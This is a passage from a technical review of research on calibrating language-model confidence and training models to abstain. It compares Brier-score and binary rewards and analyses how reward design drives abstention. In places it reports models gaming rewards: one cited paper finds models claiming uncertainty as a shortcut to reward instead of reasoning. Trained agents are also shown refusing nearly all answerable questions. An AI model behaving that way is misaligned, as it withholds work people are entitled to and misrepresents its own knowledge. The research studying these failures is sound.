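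*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the effect of wording from the effect of the threshold. The experiment used the *Nature* paper's rubric on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

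Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model whose beliefs don't depend on the threshold should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. At the 0.75 threshold, stating the rule as point penalties led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Simply permitting abstention, with no threshold, led to 55%.

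These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did abstain more as the threshold rose, but a high abstention rate after a prompt change is still poor evidence that a model has understood the stakes. The *Nature* comparison between closed and open rubrics is ambiguous in the same way, because the open rubric introduces the penalty and the instruction to abstain together.

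*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varied explicit instructions to abstain separately from the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Its questions had no correct option left, so abstaining was always right, but the prompt still offered 4 points for a correct answer and set a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. The instructions had more effect than the size of the penalty.

A model that abstains more can also withhold more correct answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *I-CALM* by making the model give its best guess after each abstention. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction.

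Zong and colleagues got a better balance from a longer prompt that asked for a confidence, gave principles of honest communication and announced scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. Under these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 70%. GPT-5 mini then withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. When they varied the parts of the prompt, the score for abstaining had the strongest effect. This fits the other results if a model's behavior depends on whether abstaining earns points but only slightly on how many.

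### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its confidence but doesn't act on it, software can decide whether to abstain. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold formula to each model's stated confidence after it had answered. At high penalties, this improved the average result on Humanity's Last Exam for all ten models they list. GPT-5-nano's score, which they divided by the size of the stakes, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. None of the models scored above 0, so always abstaining would still have been slightly better.

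Wu, Tam and colleagues split the task into three separate requests, for an answer, a confidence estimate and the decision. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, this raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. The separate requests also made the six models too cautious when the penalty for errors was small. Their average GPQA score fell from 0.34 to 0.30 under a rule that gave 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

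Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees that the system never answers more questions as the penalty rises, but it cannot correct a misleading confidence estimate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, software used questions with known answers to convert each model's judgement of its own answer into a probability. When these questions came from the same set as the test questions, the system answered 46% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got 71% of those right. This was better than the result with the "I abstain" line, which left only 7% of the questions answered. But when the software learned the conversion from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the system answered too often. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored below a model that never answered.

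## Training experiments that reward honest confidence

In theory, training with correctness minus the Brier score should move a model's stated confidence towards its true chance of being right, while training with a binary reward could leave that confidence at any level. Researchers have tested both predictions by training copies of the same model on the same questions with different rewards.

### One model, two rewards

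Damani and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one with the binary reward and the other with the Brier term added.

The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers left both necessary paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one of them in another third, and removed both in the rest. The model could work out some answers from the text but had to rely on memory for others, so high confidence was more justified on some questions than on others.

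The Brier copy wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The binary copy wrote only its reasoning and an answer. At test time, the researchers got a confidence from it by adding the start of a sentence about its confidence and letting it fill in the number.

They tested both copies on 1,000 HotpotQA questions that came with the necessary paragraphs, and on six datasets that neither copy had trained on, covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. They then repeated the experiment, training on 15,000 mathematics problems and testing on three mathematics datasets and five others.

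| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (before training) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
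| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, well within the margin of error of about three points. The stated confidence also became informative. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.69 for the Brier copy and 0.50 for the binary copy, the same as if the binary copy had stated the same confidence every time.

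One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The original model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, the binary copy named Laurence C. Smith with 100%, and the Brier copy named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%. All three answers are wrong, but the Brier copy's low confidence gives a reader some reason to doubt its answer.

In the mathematics experiment, the copy trained with the Brier score often wrote generic uncertainty analyses, so Damani and colleagues trained another copy, first on 500 such analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration error fell further, to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other datasets, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt instructing it not to do this brought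 accuracy back up to 49.8%.

### Overconfidence before and after binary training

In the table, training with binary rewards worsened calibration only on datasets the model wasn't trained on. On the task it was trained on, the binary copy was better calibrated than the original model, with an error of 0.37 instead of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.26 instead of 0.39 on mathematics.

The average confidence explains why. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its calibration error. The original model's average confidence was therefore about 93% on HotpotQA (39.7% + 53%) and on the other datasets (53.3% + 40%). After binary training, it was about 100% on both.

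Confidence rose by about 7 points on every dataset. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but grew on the other datasets, where accuracy rose by less than a point.

Most of the overconfidence predated reinforcement learning, and binary training added little to it in two other models. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. After binary training, calibration error on other datasets stayed at 0.48 for OLMo and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen. With the Brier term added to the reward, the errors fell to 0.20 and 0.17.

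Even the 7-point rise in Qwen2.5-7B may be partly due to how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. They instructed the original model to write a confidence, but had the binary copy complete a sentence already started for it. When they gave the binary copy the Brier copy's instructions, including the request for an analysis, its calibration error on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as the original model's 0.40. They did not try those instructions on the original model, so this comparison also mixes the effect of training with the effect of the instructions.

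Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results support only the weaker claim that a binary reward leaves existing overconfidence uncorrected and sometimes adds a little. The weaker claim is closer to what the theory predicts.

### The reward, the analysis and a second model

The Brier copy had a different reward from the binary copy and also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the binary copy and removed it from the Brier copy at test time.

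| Reward | Writes an analysis | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Binary | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| With Brier term | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| With Brier term | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis helped in every case, but the choice of reward mattered far more. Without the analysis, responses from the copy trained with the Brier reward averaged 113 tokens, only slightly more than the 92 from the copy trained with the binary reward.

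A developer could also keep the binary reward and use a second model to estimate confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to read the binary copy's solutions and predict whether they were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, nearly as good as the Brier copy's. On mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the Brier copy did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, this approach requires running two large models, and it did worse at separating right from wrong answers on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.58 after HotpotQA training against 0.68 for the Brier copy.

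In another test, they took the copy already trained with the binary reward and trained it further with the Brier score, applying the updates only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA slipped from 63.0% to 62.0%, and calibration error fell to 0.08 there and 0.25 elsewhere. Evidently, the model still had the information needed for a reasonable confidence after binary training, but that training hadn't rewarded it for using that information in the confidence it reported.

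### Eight rewards in the same format

Tan and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison, in which every copy of the model wrote its reasoning, answer, analysis and confidence in the same format during training. They tested the binary reward, the Brier version, the logarithmic hybrid described earlier and five other strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. They used Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) for most of the runs and repeated some with Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 E2B.

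According to the prompt for Qwen 2.5, stating higher confidence would raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. This was untrue for the copy trained with a binary reward, so that copy was instructed to be careful with its confidence but had no incentive to be.

The table gives results for four of the eight rewards on two sets of mathematics problems. The average confidence is calculated from the published accuracy and bias.

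| Reward | BigMath: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | DeepMath: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 25% | 95% | 0.70 | 16% | 93% | 0.76 |
| Binary | 67% | 99% | 0.32 | 42% | 99% | 0.57 |
| Weak penalty for overconfidence | 67% | 85% | 0.18 | 42% | 50% | 0.08 |
| With Brier term | 67% | 69% | 0.02 | 41% | 40% | 0.05 |
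| Logarithmic hybrid | 67% | 67% | 0.05 | 26% | 24% | 0.03 |

The binary copy shows the same pattern as Damani and colleagues' results. Its confidence started very high and rose slightly, while its calibration error fell because it became more accurate. Some of that gain in accuracy only made up for a poor start, since the original model got 25% or 56% of the BigMath problems right depending on the output format. But the original model's average confidence was about 95% in both formats, and even in the better one its calibration error was 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the binary copy.

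One possible reason stated confidence rises even when it earns no reward is that an update reinforces the whole response, including the confidence written in it. Before training, right answers on BigMath carried slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60, so reinforcing right answers would also have reinforced slightly higher confidence. This explanation is untested, and it cannot account for Damani and colleagues' result, because the copy they trained with binary rewards never wrote a confidence during training.

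Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation may also cause overconfidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* cites work by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, who found less overconfidence without this step. But Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues had already left it out, so it can't be the cause in their experiments.

The third reward in the table is strictly proper, so in theory it should lead to the same confidence as the Brier version. But after 500 training steps, the model was still 18 points overconfident on BigMath because the incentive was too weak. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence lowers the expected reward by 0.16 under the Brier version but by only about 0.016 under this one. Strict propriety requires honest confidence to score best in expectation, but it doesn't specify by how much. That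 margin matters a great deal when a model learns from a limited number of noisy updates.

Across the eight rewards, the more heavily a reward penalised overconfidence, the less overconfident models generally were. The two other models showed the same trend, except when Qwen 3 trained on DeepMath and produced many badly formatted responses.

The Brier copy's calibration error on BigMath was only 0.02 overall, but it was underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones. Tan and colleagues divided the problems into thirds by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved them. On the easiest third, the Brier copy was 86% confident on average and right 95% of the time. On the hardest, it was 50% confident and right 31% of the time. These errors cancel out in the overall figure because expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and ignores difficulty. The binary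 copy was about 99% confident on both thirds, so the Brier copy was still far more useful.

### Questions unlike the training questions

Users will often ask questions unlike the ones a developer trained on. In Damani and colleagues' tests on other datasets, the Brier copy's error averaged 0.21 but varied widely. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, which is still large, though much lower than the binary copy's 0.88.

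On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the binary copy had a lower calibration error than the Brier copy, 0.09 against 0.30. Both copies answered about 91% of the questions correctly. The Brier copy was much too cautious, while the binary copy's near-certainty happened to be close to its accuracy, which Damani and colleagues call a spurious correlation.

The model's confidence varied too little between datasets. The published figures imply that it averaged about 46% on SimpleQA, where the model was right 12% of the time, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but confidence was only about 15 points higher.

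Damani and colleagues found another sign of this by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The Brier copy's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the binary copy's.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compares the two rewards on two newer models, one smaller and one larger than Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA questions. For the Brier models, software withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below a threshold t. The prompt gave the binary models the threshold, but this hardly changed their behavior. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention scored 0. The table gives the average score over ten thresholds from 0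 to 0.9.

| Model | Reward | Average of eight benchmarks | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Binary | 0.072 | −0.173 | −0.213 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | With Brier term | 0.173 | −0.004 | −0.094 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Binary | 0.088 | −0.198 | −0.309 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | With Brier term | 0.146 | −0.173 | −0.311 |

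The Brier term improved the average score for both models. But it made almost no difference to the larger model on the two factual recall tests, which were least like the training questions. Every score on those two tests was below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. The Brier models also output confidence estimates only in steps of 10 percentage points, although the prompt did not require this. An outside threshold of 72% therefore has the same effect as one of 78%.

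*CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, reports a similar limit. After training on mathematics, its models were better calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA. The paper treats SimpleQA separately because the models got only about 5% of those questions right, so the calibration figures rest on few correct answers.

Models trained with the same strictly proper score can also end up with different calibration errors. Gan and colleagues used the same data and scores to train several models to give a probability for each listed option. Qwen3.5-4B was right on 73.8% of the test questions and had a calibration error of 0.113. SmolLM2-1.7B was right on only 58.4% but had a lower calibration error of 0.069.

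### What a model learns about its own accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates what a model relies on when it predicts whether it will be right. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model answered without writing its reasoning, so the researchers could read the exact probability it gave each option. They defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the correct option.

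They then added a small trainable component to each model and trained it to predict that accuracy before the model answered. The loss was the squared gap between prediction and accuracy, so an honest prediction minimized it. They tested the models on topics left out of the training questions.

The training worked well by the usual measures. Before it, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation between the trained prediction and accuracy was 0.73. (Some of the improvement may come from reading the prediction directly instead of asking for it in words.)

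But on many questions the prediction instead tracked what Yax and colleagues call output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Suppose there are four options and a model gives 97% probability to one and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 97% if the first option is correct and 1% if another one is, but its consistency is 0.88 in both cases. A model that uses consistency to predict its accuracy will therefore be confidently wrong when it strongly favours an incorrect option.

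On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained prediction correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the prediction correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

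The difference seems to depend on how close a question is to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems were a new category but very similar to the training problems, whereas the medical test covered separate topics such as ophthalmology. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions tracked their true accuracy on new arithmetic problems but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between each of 38,581 test questions and the nearest training questions, and found that predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the distance grew.

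They interpret the result as showing two kinds of self-knowledge. Early in training, a model learns to tell how settled its answer is, which it can do on any question. Later in training, it can also learn its track record on particular topics, much as an outside observer could, but this knowledge applies only to similar questions.

### Why a correct incentive is not enough

A proper reward encourages a model to use the information it has about its own reliability, but does not add to that information. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and has no information about which 30 are wrong. Its best policy is to state 70% confidence in every answer, which makes it perfectly calibrated and gives it an average Brier score of 0.21. A model that could identify the 30 errors could score 0, but no change to the scoring rule would provide the information needed to identify them.

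Pretraining makes such cases likely. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false statements, and that a model may be as confident in a false statement as in a true one. Its internal state could then look the same in both cases, so the model might be unable to detect the error from that state.

A model trained this way can still be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. It learned the figure of 70% from its record on the training questions. On obscure facts, the same internal signal might accompany only 12 right answers in 100, but the model will still state something near 70% if no training question has corrected it. The incentive to be honest applied only during training, and the overstated figure may be the model's best estimate. The Brier copy's overconfidence on SimpleQA fits this explanation, although Damani and colleagues did not test what its confidence was based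 on.

Binary training may also make consistency a less reliable sign of accuracy, because it pushes a model towards giving its most common answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. A model that bases its confidence on its consistency would then become more confident in its errors. The Brier term does not prevent this push towards consistency. Yax and colleagues' experiment does not show whether this happens, because they trained only the predictions and left the models' answers unchanged.

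Their results come from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning. A model that reasons at length can sometimes find a contradiction or check a calculation, which gives it evidence it lacked when it first chose an answer. In Damani and colleagues' ablation, writing an analysis improved calibration under both rewards, which is consistent with this.

Damani and colleagues suggest training on more varied questions to improve calibration beyond the training topics. If Yax and colleagues are right, this should help most on topics close to the added questions, where the model can learn how often it is right. On other topics, its confidence would still depend mainly on how settled its answer is.

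## Training experiments that reward saying "I don't know"

In the experiments with confidence rewards, the model answered every question and stated how sure it was. Other researchers let the model choose between answering and saying "I don't know". They tested whether a binary reward trains the model to stop abstaining, and whether a three-way reward, with separate values for correct answers, abstentions and errors, can make it abstain again.

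### An abstention among 16 responses

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A response's advantage is the gap between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

Under a binary reward, one lucky correct answer among 16 responses gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26, whether it is an error or an abstention.

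Errors and abstentions get the same advantage, but abstentions disappear while errors remain because correct answers and errors both come from attempting the question. Suppose the model gives 16 responses to a question, of which three are correct, nine are wrong, and four are abstentions. Each correct answer has an advantage of +2.08, and every other response has −0.48. The 12 attempts therefore average +0.16, while the abstentions average −0.48. The updates make attempting more likely and abstaining less likely, even though three-quarters of the attempts were wrong.

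### Abstention under a binary reward

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine. The models had to answer from memory. The table shows the models' results on other questions from the same set, including results from two kinds of training discussed below.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
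|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (original model) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (original model) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
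| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention in both models, even on three sets of questions they had not trained on. Its effect on error rates differed between the models. Llama had rarely abstained, so its gain in knowledge outweighed the lost abstentions and its error rate fell by about 12 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its error rate rose by about 18 points.

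Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found much the same with a reward of −1 for everything except a correct answer. Without retrieved documents, their two models abstained on about 15% of questions across four benchmarks before training. Afterwards, one abstained on less than 1% and the other never did, and both models' error rates rose by about 10 points.

### A reward with three values

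Wei, Yang and colleagues' main method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. The original model got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. After training with a binary reward, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. With the three-way reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered the error rate by 20 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by less than four.

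Gao and colleagues used the same three reward values on Natural Questions and got a much worse tradeoff. Llama's share of correct answers was 21 points lower than with binary training, and Qwen's was 25 points lower. In one run, with 64 questions in each batch, the model soon abstained on everything. Every response then earned 0, so no response had an advantage and training had no further effect. They call this the "abstention trap".

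The group arithmetic explains how training produces this result. If 15 responses are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.9, as large as the lucky correct answer got under the binary reward. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the abstention reward in such a group, so with errors at −1, an abstention worth −0.9 gets the same +3.9 as one worth 0.

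Groups that mix abstentions with correct answers instead discourage abstention, so the outcome depends on which kind of group is more common. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, groups containing only errors and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention. *UCPO* (2026) describes the same problem on difficult tasks, where the model claims uncertainty as a shortcut to reward and stops trying to reason its way to an answer.

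Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward for each response depend on the other responses in its group. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage of training, they use this reward on half the questions and the ordinary binary reward on the rest, so that the model improves its answers but still abstains. In the second stage, they use the new reward on every question.

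Both stages matter. Without the second stage, Llama got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong. When the first stage used only the new reward, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model never abstained again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

KARL scored best in seven of eight comparisons on a reliability measure that penalises both guessing and excessive caution. Its advantage is less clear under the fixed three-way reward's own scoring, which subtracts errors from correct answers. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 26.0 points per 100 questions with KARL and 23.4 with the fixed reward, while Qwen scored 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the fixed reward. Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions with the fixed reward, but a model that knows few of the answers should abstain often if an error loses as many points as a correct answer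 gains.

KARL also encourages the model to answer at a much lower probability of being correct. If the model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, a group of 16 answers will include at least one correct answer about 81% of the time, in which case KARL penalises abstention. This suits a developer who wants to keep accuracy high, but not a reader who wants answers only when they are probably right.

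### Why error penalties can silence a model

A model can even stop answering questions it could answer correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens when a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error incurs a fixed penalty.

In one simulation, a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is therefore to answer only the easy questions. But a model that starts by answering nearly everything loses about 1.5 points per question on average, and the quickest way for it to improve is to answer fewer of both the easy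 and hard questions.

Once the model has almost stopped answering, it gets little chance to correct the mistake. If it answers with probability p, the update to its tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to 0 when p is close to 0. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to pull it back, because that pull shrinks by the same factor. The penalty is also small: at a typical weight of 0.01, a model that began by answering 88% of the time loses only about 0.02 points per question by abstaining completely.

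The same factor determines how fast the collapse proceeds. When p is small, each update changes the tendency to answer by an amount proportional to p, which lowers p by an amount proportional to p². As a result, p shrinks like 1/t, where t is training time, and the average reward rises towards 0 like −1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. A developer watching the reward would see it improve steadily while the model answered less and less often.

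Che and colleagues' proof needs three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, so that becoming cautious about hard questions also makes the model cautious about easy ones.
- Abstention must be something the model chooses during training.

In the models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The first is common on difficult factual questions. At least 33 of the models that Jackson and colleagues tested for *AA-Omniscience* in 2025 scored below zero with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

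Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose 15 responses abstain and one answers. A correct answer gets an advantage of +3.9 and a wrong one gets −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The updates then encourage answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even though a penalty of 9 should set the threshold for answering at 90%. So the same training can produce too few answers on some questions and too many on others, and raising the penalty does not fix this.

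To test the theory on language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA and PopQA, choosing the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They followed 500 questions that the model usually got right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's typical probability of answering one of these questions fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten updates. When they forced it to answer, it was still right about 95% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

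They then repeated the training with the rewards from the hard questions switched off, and the model kept answering the easy ones, so the hard questions had caused it to stop answering. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out that step as the cause. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 updates. That was a single run, and few developers would wait so long for a model that appeared to have stopped learning.

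They fix this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and they apply the confidence threshold only when people use the model. The training reward combines a Brier score with a larger reward for correctness. In the smaller model, the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a written confidence would work as well.

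Wei, Yang and colleagues' success does not contradict the theory, because their penalty was 1 and their training data may not have met the first condition. The two three-way experiments fit this explanation. The table compares the original models' scores with how often the models abstained after training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Model and test | Correct minus wrong before training | Abstained after training |
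|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG with documents | +10.6 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | +5.3 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG from memory | −4.4 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | −16.6 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG from memory | −17.4 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | −21.5 | 83% |

Models with worse starting scores generally abstained more. A model that followed the threshold perfectly would also abstain more on questions it knew less about, so this pattern alone does not show how much of the abstention was excessive.

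### Varying the reward for abstaining

If correct answers earn 1, errors earn −1 and abstentions earn r, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with different values of r on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option to each question's original four.

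| Model | r | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
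| Qwen3 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

At r = −0.5, neither model abstained, which is the right policy because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being correct. Higher values of r produced more abstention, as they should, but often lost too many correct answers for the errors they prevented. Before training, Qwen with the "I don't know" option got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training at r = 0 reduced its correct answers by about 10 percentage points and prevented almost no errors. Training at r = 0.3 reduced both correct answers and errors by about 17 points.

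Granite trained at r = 0.3 abstained on every question, which earned it 0.3 points per question. The version trained at r = 0 would have earned about 0.32 under the same reward by answering only the fifth of the questions it was most sure about. The test had only about 100 questions, so this difference and Qwen's poor result at r = 0 could both be due to chance. But Granite's jump from 7% abstention to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

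In other experiments, changing the abstention reward had almost no effect on how often models answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL with the abstention reward r set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and three sets of factual questions. Under these rewards, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively, but the models answered an average of 55%, 56% and 55% of the questions.

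Part of the explanation may be that the size of r affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three kinds of response: correct answers, errors and abstentions. In a group with just two kinds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of r. Groups with all three are probably more common on multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed, which could explain why Jha and colleagues found such a strong effect. Nobody has tested this directly.

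Wei, Yang and colleagues' own results with retrieved documents fall in between. The abstention rate was 15% at r = −0.5, 24% at r = 0 and 34% at r = 0.5. They preferred r = 0 because it gave the highest number of correct answers minus errors, but that measure also gives abstentions 0 points. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained at r = 0.5 would have scored slightly higher than the one trained at r = 0, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2.

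### Search agents that stop searching

Abstaining takes less work than a long search, which gives a model that can search the web another reason to abstain too soon. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned a fixed reward.

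With no reward for refusing, the agent got 49.3% of questions right and refused 1.7%. With a reward of only 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% and got none right. At that reward, it should still have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. By refusing almost every question, it earned about 0.05 points per question, a tenth of what the agent with no reward for refusing earned.

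The way advantages are calculated within a group may explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. When every search in a group fails, a single refusal gets the same large advantage whether it is worth 0.05 or 0.5, and gets no advantage only if it is worth exactly 0.

AWA-RL adjusts the reward to each question. It first estimates p, the agent's chance of answering correctly, and sets the basic reward for refusing to 1 − p^γ, where γ is the "courage" factor. If the estimate is still accurate, the agent does better by answering when p is above 50% for γ = 1, or above about 25% for γ = 0.2. During training, AWA-RL also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than these estimates imply, and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

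With γ = 0.2, the agent refused 24.6% of the time and got 45.9% right. Results improved further when the agent first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. The table shows results for those agents.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
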